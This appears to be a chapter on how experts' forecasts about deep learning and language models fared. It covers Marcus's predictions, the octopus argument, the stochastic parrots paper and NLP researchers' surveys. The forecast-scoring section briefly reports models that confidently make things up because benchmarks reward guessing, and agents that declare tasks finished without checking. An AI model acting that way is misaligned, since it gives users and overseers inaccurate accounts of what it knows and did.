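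In "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), Michael Strevens argued that scientists give nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first because a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. A rule that also rewarded latecomers would draw too many people to the weaker method, while the priority rule keeps most of them on the stronger one and still leaves a prize for the few who try the other. The rule also makes quarrels like Schmidhuber's predictable, because nearly all the credit depends on having the earlier date.

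Kevin Zollman's model, in "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), is closest to the history of neural networks. His scientists don't know how good each method is. They use whichever looks better and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If a new method works 60% of the time and the established one 50%, the new method has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials. If everyone hears of such a result and switches to the established method, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If a few stubborn people carry on to a hundred trials, the chance that the new method succeeds less than half the time is under 2%. Zollman found that either poor communication or strong initial convictions can preserve a good method for long enough, but that a community with both may take far too long to agree.

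Neural networks really were worse for many purposes in the 1990s, unlike the method in Zollman's example, which was merely unlucky. They improved when data and computing power did, and the minority made sure that somebody still knew how to train them when that happened. These models can't establish that five laboratories was the right number, however, since nobody in 2000 knew the probabilities that would go into the table.

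The neural network researchers' persistence is easier to admire because the networks won. Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as explicit rules, in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. According to Cardon and colleagues, everyone in AI admired Cyc and no one used it. Lenat was no less persistent than Hinton. If twenty unpopular research programmes each have a 5% chance of success, one will succeed on average, and historians will write about the courage of its researchers while the other nineteen are forgotten. A symbolic AI researcher today who cites the neural network minority as a precedent is therefore citing one success among an unknown number of unpopular programmes.

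Even the winners were loyal to some ideas they turned out not to need. After 2006 the group put much of its effort into training layers without labels, and slides from LeCun (2013) describe his object recognition networks of 2009 and 2010 as combining this method with ordinary training. But the network that won in 2012 learned only from labelled photographs.

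## Predictions of a wall from cognitive science and symbolic AI, 2012–2026

Gary Marcus began forecasting the limits of deep learning about six weeks after Krizhevsky presented the ImageNet result in Florence. In the New Yorker article *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), he called the technique only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines. He wrote that it had no way to represent causal relationships, such as those between diseases and their symptoms, and no obvious way to make logical inferences. He also expected it to struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". He continued making such forecasts for fourteen years, which makes him the best-documented critic of deep learning.

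### What Marcus had at stake

Marcus came to AI from cognitive science, and his main claim in *The Algebraic Mind* was that neural networks need a way to represent variables. A network that learned to reason without one would be evidence against his claim. He later wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. His newsletter had 50,000 subscribers when he published *Review of past predictions* at the start of 2025, and as a well-known critic of deep learning, he would lose standing if its limits disappeared.

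Marcus forecast deep learning's limits as a scientist and author, but as an entrepreneur he could profit from the technique. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Joyner (2017) reported in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* that he then launched Uber's AI laboratory. In an essay for Nautilus, Marcus wrote that his company had used deep learning and that he would be "crazy to ignore it". He later co-founded Robust.AI, a robotics company.

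### The ten problems of 2018

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning. He wrote that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to handle the nested structure of sentences, struggled with inferences that go beyond a text, and was opaque. It also made little use of existing knowledge, could not inherently tell causation from correlation, assumed a stable world, gave answers that people could not fully trust, and was hard to engineer with. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the systems of 2017 rather than forecasting later ones.

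His underlying argument was that networks interpolate between their training examples but cannot reliably extrapolate beyond them, as his earlier network had shown when it learned to copy only even numbers. He had good evidence from newer systems. When researchers at the company Vicarious made small changes to the video game Breakout, such as moving the paddle to a different height, a program that had mastered the game failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks that answered questions about passages of text, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when distracting sentences were added to the passages.

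Some of Marcus's claims went beyond the systems he examined. He defined a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition like this. He also thought that commonsense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, "essentially lie outside the scope" of what deep learning is suited to. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could usually use an invented word properly after reading its definition, and later LLMs have little trouble answering the question about the shirt.

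Marcus had in mind a network trained on examples of one task. An LLM's training text covers most things that people write about, so a question far outside the training data of a 2017 network may be well inside an LLM's. His distinction between interpolation and extrapolation may still be sound, but it can be used to make forecasts only if someone can identify beforehand which problems lie outside the training data. As in 2001, he wanted to keep neural networks and combine them with symbolic techniques.

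### Lake, Pearl and Kambhampati

In "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues made the related argument that people learn faster than neural networks because they start with some grasp of objects and other minds, and build models of how things work. They cited a DeepMind network that had practised the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as a professional player, and still scored less than a tenth as much. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero reached the human median across 26 such games after two hours of play, although it remained far below people at Frostbite. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead, so its success supports the argument for models but not the argument for building in knowledge of objects.

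Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, had a mathematical objection. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he wrote that deep learning had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", a line that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* reprinted. Suppose that X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that they agree in 80% of cases. Write do(X = 1) for stepping in and setting X to 1. Then

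- if X causes Y, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8
- if Y causes X, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

Both cases produce identical data, so no system that only observes X and Y can tell which is true, however much data it has.

This proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to a system that reads about experiments and causes, so it doesn't support a forecast about LLMs. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 chose the right direction of causation for 97% of the pairs in a standard test, though they found signs that it had memorised some of the test. Pearl acknowledged in an interview that year that LLMs get around his restriction, because the people who wrote their training text already had causal models. This was a statement against interest, since it damaged his own research programme.

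Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has spent much of his career on automated planning, a branch of symbolic AI. In 2022 he and his students published "Large Language Models Still Can't Plan", which tested models on rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 later solved about a third of these problems. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 97.8% of them, but only 52.8% when the researchers disguised the same problems with meaningless names. A conventional planning program solved them all. Kambhampati classes models like o1 separately, as "large reasoning models", so by his definition their success does not refute the 2022 title. He also has a stake in the question, since he proposes that LLMs suggest plans and symbolic programs check them.

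### The bitter lesson and a better one

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had all made the same mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but those programs were eventually overtaken by search and learning, two general methods that could use more computation. As a rough estimate, if some hand-written knowledge makes a program as good as one with ten times the computation, and affordable computation doubles every two years, the advantage lasts 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years. A researcher can finish a doctorate and win a grant in that time, and so may have good personal reasons to keep writing rules.

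Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded Robust.AI with Marcus and others later that year, replied to Sutton within a week in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the networks that won at image recognition also contained human knowledge, because their designers had built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in an image. People also had to choose the networks' structure and label the photographs. In his view, researchers had moved the human effort elsewhere and stopped counting it. He added that computing power was no longer getting cheaper as quickly as Sutton's argument needed.

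Brooks was right about the networks of 2012. The year after he wrote, however, Google researchers found that a network with much less built-in knowledge of images could beat the older design if it first trained on about 300 million pictures, but did worse with only ImageNet's 1.3 million. This is roughly what Sutton would predict, but it also shows that human knowledge helps when data are scarce.

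In 2025 Sutton still said that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). The same article describes researchers who think he overstates his case, and gives the example of Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves. Marcus counts a program that searches such a tree as partly symbolic, but search is also one of Sutton's two general methods for using computation, so both can claim Stockfish as support.

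### From GPT-2 to "hitting a wall"

Marcus tested language models himself. In "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence" (2020), he gave GPT-2 a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. The model's completion put the total at seventeen. Later that year, he and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who has put a teaspoon of grape juice in some cranberry juice, and the model generated the continuation "drink it. You are now dead."

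Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis counted 71 correct answers from GPT-3 to their 157 questions. They had chosen the questions to look for weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-3 would fail in ordinary use. Newer versions soon answered many of the published examples correctly. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because the examples could have entered the training data, but it does show that a list of errors is a poor guide to what the next model will get wrong.

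In his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus objected, correctly, that the scaling laws measure prediction, not comprehension, and might not hold forever. He also wrote that deep learning might "already" be running into scaling limits, and cited studies from DeepMind and Google in which larger models improved little in truthfulness or reasoning. As further evidence, he described a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep learning entry by about three to one at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time.

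A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 57% for its predecessor. The improvement showed that developers had not reached a wall in 2022. Nobody outside the company could tell how much of it came from scale, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size and its training data included some similar problems.

Marcus renewed the argument in *How to Rethink A.I.* (2025), an essay for the New York Times. He conceded that scaling had "worked for a while" but said that it had begun to stop working. His example was xAI's Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and in his judgement was only moderately better. The scaling curves imply diminishing returns, though, so a small improvement from a large increase in training doesn't contradict them. Such a result matters more to investors, who have to decide whether the improvement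 is worth the cost.

### Scoring the forecasts

The claims that have lasted best are about reliability. In December 2022 Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still often make things up, and at the start of 2025 he expected the same of that year's models. OpenAI researchers explained part of the reason in September 2025. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. On one set of factual questions, a small version of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 75% for the older o4-mini. Also in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

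A columnist who builds AI systems for companies wrote in *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (Infobae, 2026) that newer models were less likely than earlier ones to declare a task finished without checking, lose track of long jobs or get stuck when a tool failed. He added that none of these faults had disappeared by November 2026.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, also fell short in 2025. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport described one that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. He made an exception for programming, where agents such as Claude Code did well.

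| Marcus's claim | Date | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning has no obvious way to make logical inferences | November 2012 | Two LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Failed, if read as a forecast |
| It cannot learn an abstraction from a verbal definition | January 2018 | GPT-3 used newly defined words in 2020 | True then, failed as a forecast |
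| Commonsense problems lie essentially outside its scope | January 2018 | LLMs routinely answer his sample questions | Failed |
| Generalising beyond the training data needs other kinds of solution | January 2018 | Networks have passed some of the tests he cited but still do worse on disguised problems | Unclear |
| If driverless cars disappoint, AI could face a sharp downturn in funding | January 2018 | Driverless cars came late and to few cities, while investment in AI grew | Failed |
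| Deep learning may already be running into scaling limits | March 2022 | GPT-4 was much better a year later | Failed for 2022 |
| Developers will not be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs | December 2022 | GPT-4 often broke required formats, but a 2024 successor could follow them exactly | Held for GPT-4, failed for its successors |
| AI will still make things up | January 2025 | Wrong answers became less common but continued | Held |
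| Agents will be far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | January 2025 | Agents did well at programming and poorly at most office work | Held, if programming is a narrow use |
| There will be no AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | No system won general acceptance as AGI | Held |
| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025 | January 2025 | OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later | Failed |
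| There will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | December 2025 | An OpenAI co-founder says recent models qualify, but there is no agreed definition | Unclear |

Most of the failed predictions are about what deep learning could do at all or how investors would react, and most of the successful ones are about how dependably it works. A different choice of claims would change the totals, so they don't show what percentage of Marcus's predictions were right.

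In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. But some were very safe, such as his predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. If each prediction had been 95% likely, a forecaster with no special insight would also have expected about sixteen successes. His forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2025 deserves more credit, because Elon Musk had publicly guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of that year.

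Some of his other forecasts are hard to prove wrong. His list for 2024 included "no massive advance", which he would count as correct if OpenAI released no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Since 2023 he has also suggested, without giving a date, that OpenAI might someday be seen as the WeWork of AI, after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed. Marcus has also admitted mistakes, writing in *Review of past predictions* that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" and that 2024 had not been quite the year of disillusionment he expected.

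### Do symbolic tools confirm the critics?

Marcus's largest claim of success is about neurosymbolic AI. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Most of the code was a harness, the conventional software that passes information to the model and carries out its requests. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, most of it if-then rules, and called it classical symbolic AI. He wrote that Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) called Claude Code's success complete vindication of everything he had said since 2001.

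An LLM that uses a code interpreter writes a short program as text. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Asked for 48,217 × 3,906, the model can write the multiplication and get 188,335,602 back. The interpreter ensures that the arithmetic is correct, but the model can still set up the wrong calculation.

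Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gives the symbolic part a larger role. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million mathematics problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A neural network then searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and the network learned from those that passed. People translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of the six. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved another. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard.

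Whether these systems confirm the critics depends on what "neurosymbolic" means. The table applies three possible definitions, each stricter than the one before:

| System | An explicit program does part of the work | People wrote knowledge of the subject into that program | Designers built variables into the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | Yes, rules of geometry | No |
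| AlphaProof | Yes | Partly, the rules of proof but not how to find one | No |
| LLM with a code interpreter | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Code | Yes | Mostly no | No |

Marcus uses the broadest definition of a hybrid, and he was already using it in 2022, when he counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as one because it combined a network with tree search. By that definition his forecast that hybrids would do well is correct, but they were already doing well by 2016, when AlphaGo beat a world champion. Almost any useful product would also qualify, since a network needs ordinary software to do anything outside itself.

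Under the middle definition, AlphaGeometry 2 supports the critics, but Claude Code mostly doesn't. As Infobae notes, the builders of expert systems wrote specialists' knowledge into the rules, while in today's agents the model supplies that knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. The strictest definition is closest to what Marcus wanted in *The Algebraic Mind*, and none of the four systems meets it. Some LLMs seem to have learned something like variables, but their designers didn't build them in.

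Even the leading advocates of neurosymbolic AI haven't settled what counts as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count code interpreters as a neurosymbolic approach, but in a footnote they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a program built for logical reasoning. They also consider symbolic tools used during training. If those count, most recent reasoning models are neurosymbolic, because their developers train them partly on problems whose answers a program can check.

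Agreeing on a definition in 2022 would have separated two claims that Marcus often makes together. One is that symbolic tools make neural networks more useful, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that a model followed a required format 93% of the time with training alone, and 100% of the time when a rule also blocked any departure from the format.

The other claim is that networks cannot reason well without such tools. If both sides had agreed to test this at the Mathematical Olympiad, counting any separate symbolic program used while solving the problems as a tool, the critics would have been ahead in 2024. In 2025, LLMs from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, a gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language without a formal proof checker. The two years are not directly comparable, because the problems were different and the companies did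 not fully explain their training. But the 2025 result is strong evidence against the claim that a network needs an external symbolic reasoner for mathematics at that level.

The same disagreement arose over a 2025 study by Apple researchers, who asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. The models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones. Marcus called the study *A knockout blow for LLMs* in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. Willison, a software developer, thought the study got far more attention than it deserved and noted that the models ran out of room to write their answers.

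The limit on output length cannot be the whole explanation. If each move takes about ten tokens, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room to write out the solution for up to 12 disks, and the models failed on puzzles with fewer disks. But many of them could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus would say that the program is symbolic AI. His opponents can reply that the model wrote it, so it had learned the procedure even though, like most people, it could not carry out a thousand steps without a mistake.

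The size of a harness does not show how much it contributes. One study estimated that 98.4% of Claude Code's source was infrastructure around a simple loop, but most of the knowledge about programming is in the model's weights, which are not in that code. Changing either the harness or the model while keeping the other fixed is more informative. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, Infobae reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to the model. With the minimal harness, the best score by any model rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. A better harness can therefore help a great deal, as Marcus argues, but he is wrong to leave the model out of the explanation.

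Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, he said, nearly everything left is for security, permissions and automatic checks. He works for the company that sells the model, so he has a stake in this account. If he is right, the symbolic part increasingly serves to restrict what the model can do rather than to substitute for its reasoning.

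In November 2026 Marcus accused AI companies of hiding their use of symbolic methods, partly so that they could raise money more easily with a simple story about scaling. The accusation is weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about harnesses, though they call the work software engineering and avoid the word "symbolic". Marcus regards the symbolic additions as patches and wants the field to start again. He still expects AI to need explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models (internal models of how a system's surroundings change), but he has set no date for checking that prediction.

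## Disputes over language models in NLP before ChatGPT, 2018–2022

Marcus criticised language models as a cognitive scientist, and NLP researchers were having a similar argument among themselves. In 2018 Google researchers introduced BERT, a language model that soon raised scores on many of the field's standard tests. They described part of its training as a way to get a model that "understands sentence relationships". The same year, researchers argued at length on Twitter about whether a program can learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020) formalised the case that it cannot in *Climbing towards NLU*.

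### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, defined a language model as any system whose only training is to predict strings of text. A communicative intent, in their terms, is what a speaker wants to get across, for example that someone should open a window. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey. To understand e is to work out i. Their argument is roughly this:

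1. Communicative intents concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain expressions but no intents.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the pairs.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

They supported the third premise, the contentious one, with a story. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can keep up small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and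 cannot help.

Bender and Koller also cited research on children, including a report that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it. Their account of language learning relies on interaction with other people and does not draw on Chomsky's theory of innate grammar. But evidence about how children learn cannot show that a machine trained on far more text must learn the same way.

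Critics had better evidence that high scores can mislead. On a test that asks which of two assumptions an argument depends on, BERT scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that words such as "not" predicted many of the answers. When they added a negated version of each question so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

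Both linguists had a professional stake in whether models could learn meaning from text alone, because fewer people would need their work if models could. Bender had spent much of her career on grammars that computers can use, and Koller worked on programs that translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning.

### The bear and the sum

In an appendix, Bender and Koller tried a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in place of the octopus. They had it continue a story in which a man chased by a bear asks a survivalist what to do with some sticks. One completion included advice to punch the bear and run to the store. They also gave it the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. The answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one completion had no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

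That claim was testable, and it was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May, was a pure language model by their definition. In OpenAI's tests, with worked examples in its prompt, it got all of the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones right. It probably had not memorized the answers, because a search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums found only 17. But it got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, so it had not learned a method that works for numbers of any length.

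LLMs of 2026 handle both the bear and the sum easily, but they are a poor test of Bender and Koller's argument because developers also train them on instructions, people's ratings and often images. Bender and Koller had conceded that a system could learn some meaning from such data, so strictly speaking, their conclusion doesn't apply to ChatGPT or most of the chatbots that followed it.

GPT-3's success at arithmetic doesn't refute the conclusion either, because a defender can reply that arithmetic turned out not to require meaning. Bender and Koller had already offered a similar reply about translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs ever matched those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might mean that accurate translation doesn't require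 understanding. A claim about meaning that can be defended this way against any success doesn't predict what machines will be able to do.

Some philosophers now defend such a claim without relying on doubts about performance. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that LLMs lack the intentions that meaningful speech requires. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from LLM outputs.

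### Michael's reply

Julian Michael, a doctoral student in computer science at Bender's university, responded within weeks in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He pointed out that the thesis implies only that a system trained on text will fail some sufficiently sensitive test. Gwern had run the appendix's prompts through GPT-3, which got the sums right and gave reasonable advice about the bear after he reworked the prompt. Michael thought this missed the point of the story, which was to show what the octopus lacked. But he said readers should be equally sceptical of GPT-2's failures as evidence for the thesis.

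He also objected to using those failures as evidence because GPT-2's training rewarded plausible continuations of web text, and a plausible story can contain terrible advice. Similarly, when a researcher asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ___", its top suggestions were "robin" and "bird", because its training rewarded likely words whether or not they made the sentence true. A wrong answer may therefore mean that nobody has found a suitable prompt. OpenAI's results in early 2022 support this. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

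Michael's most important point concerns the third premise. Suppose the octopus has learned where every colour word falls on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but not what these words refer to. It then comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light, warm and saturated colours and their opposites. It can now use "lavender" correctly without being shown anything lavender. Michael concluded that the octopus learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

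The octopus might be missing very little. If it doesn't know which of the three scales is which, or which end of each is which, there are 3! × 2³ = 48 ways to match the scales to what it sees, and six yes-or-no answers are enough to pick the right one. So the premise can be true even if text supplies nearly all of the structure. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive colours, with a closer match for warm colours than for cool ones.

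Text can also contain some of the missing information. Bender and Koller had said that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run a program, because its training data would not include inputs and outputs. But programmers write tests into their code, such as a line stating that a function given 3 should return 9. Bender and Koller acknowledged this and replied that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise such tests. Michael answered that predicting the end of such a line already amounts to working out what the function returns. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 800 short Python functions, and it predicted the output correctly for 81% of them when it could reason step by step. GPT-4 was not a pure language model, so this supports Michael only indirectly.

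He saw some merit in the thesis. He noted that a language model learns what people tend to write, which includes facts, common beliefs and claims in the news, and that nothing in its training gives the facts special status. This point has held up better than the examples in the appendix, since LLMs learned to do addition but continued to make things up long afterwards.

### What the parrots paper predicted

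Bender wrote her next paper on the subject, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (under a pseudonym). The paper gave critics their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", which describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other matters, such as the energy used in training, the prejudices in internet text and how easily readers mistake fluent output for someone's considered words.

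The paper doesn't name a task that larger models would never perform, or give a date. It says that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form, but it doesn't list those tasks, so the claim rules nothing out. People who cite the phrase as a failed forecast about ability usually attribute to the paper a prediction it didn't make.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) makes the testable claim that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from written records of the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So predicting sequences can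 produce a model of a simple world. However, an Othello record determines the board completely, while ordinary text leaves out a great deal about the world it describes.

Gebru and Mitchell worked for Google, which used BERT in its search engine. The company asked that the paper be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after she objected, although Google said she had resigned. Her employment gave her a reason to keep quiet about the risks of language models, but she specialised in the ethics of AI, a field that gains from attention to those risks.

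### Underclaiming

Samuel Bowman of New York University thought that some of his colleagues, in trying to counter hype, had begun to mislead people by understating what NLP systems could do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argued that NLP papers often reported the failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones.

His main example was the 2017 study by Jia and Liang that Marcus also cited, in which adding distracting sentences to passages made question-answering networks much less accurate. The study was sound, and other researchers kept citing it as evidence that current systems could not handle such distractions. But Jia and Liang had tested no large pretrained models like BERT, and by 2019 newer networks had cut the error rate on the same passages roughly in half. These networks still did worse with the distractions than without them, so it would have been accurate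 to say that the weakness was real but shrinking.

Such mistakes can be innocent, since a paper takes months to write and review, and many university groups could not run the largest models. The choice of questions can also mislead. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and researchers build a test from the other 5%, that model will score zero, while a quite different model with the same overall ability may do much better.

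Researchers can also explain away a success. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test common sense with questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that in 2015 somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's designers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She said the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". Systems later scored above 90%, and researchers found that some questions were easier than intended, so her answer was partly right. But as Michael noted, someone who always answers this way can never learn from the evidence.

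Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous because it undermines the credibility researchers need to warn about present harms and leaves people unprepared for more capable systems. He also had loyalties. He thanked contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where many people expect very powerful AI, and received money from Apple and from Wendy Schmidt and her husband Eric, a former head of Google. He later joined Anthropic. These ties do not affect his central complaint, because readers can check which systems a paper tested and when they appeared.

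### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

Michael and Bowman were among the eleven organisers of the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed how many others would. They greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling. Michael and colleagues analysed the answers of 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of the roughly 6,300 people who met that condition.

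| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 61% | 12 to 19 points too low |
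| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

Few respondents agreed with the statement about scaling, even though it allowed for any computing power and data that could exist this century. Two years after the octopus paper, the field was evenly divided on whether a model can learn to understand language from text alone, and respondents were aware of the split. If the model could also train on images or other data, 67% thought it could understand language.

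The sample was not representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. More than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. The sample's makeup probably doesn't explain the result on scaling. Even if half of the respondents from Asia and the Pacific had agreed with the statement about scaling, weighting them at 26% would raise overall agreement only to about 23%.

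### Stakes in the survey

If stakes in funding or employment largely determined these opinions, people in industry should have been much more optimistic about scaling than academics. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between a respondent's background and an answer, and the one between sector and the scaling statement is not among them. It was therefore no stronger than the weakest on the list, 0.19, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers. Sector mattered more for the question about other disciplines, where 85% of academics and 68% of people in industry agreed.

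Respondents' opinions were more closely related to one another. Those who thought private firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale (correlation 0.43). Opinions also differed by region, with 61% of Americans thinking a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans. Having a stake in the question might explain part of that gap, but so might differences in training or in what people mean by "understand".

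Sector is a crude measure of a researcher's stake, though. A professor who trains language models and a professor who writes grammars both count as academics, but only the second has much to lose from scaling. Comparing subfields would be more informative, but the smallest had only about 20 respondents. If a group of that size split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, so only a very large difference would be detectable.

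The survey also doesn't show who changed their mind after ChatGPT. The closest thing to a repeat is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They were AI researchers in general and answered a different question, so the two percentages don't measure a trend.

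The forecast about 2030 could still come true, but so far it looks more likely to fail, because the leading LLMs of 2026 are still mostly transformers that learn to predict text and then learn from ratings or from problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning, which developers use in the later stages of training, owes something to psychologists' theories of how animals learn, including one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, and a generous judge might count that in the forecast's favor. But the versions that developers use for LLMs have little to do with those theories, and the surveyors had asked about clear inspiration from specific results.

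## NLP researchers whose topics language models took over, 2020–2026

By the end of 2022, many NLP researchers had seen a language model perform in seconds tasks they had studied for years. This gave them a reason to hope that language models would soon reach a limit, because their old topics might then matter again. If such hopes shape forecasts, these researchers should have predicted limits more often than colleagues whose topics had not been taken over.

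### What researchers lost

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for its oral history, and few of them had expected language models to take over their topics. Tom McCoy, now at Yale, recalled that when Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, his research team discussed whether to look into it and decided that it was "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin still doesn't think the transformer is the right model of how to process language, but he said he hadn't realised that "that very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things if someone trained it on enough data.

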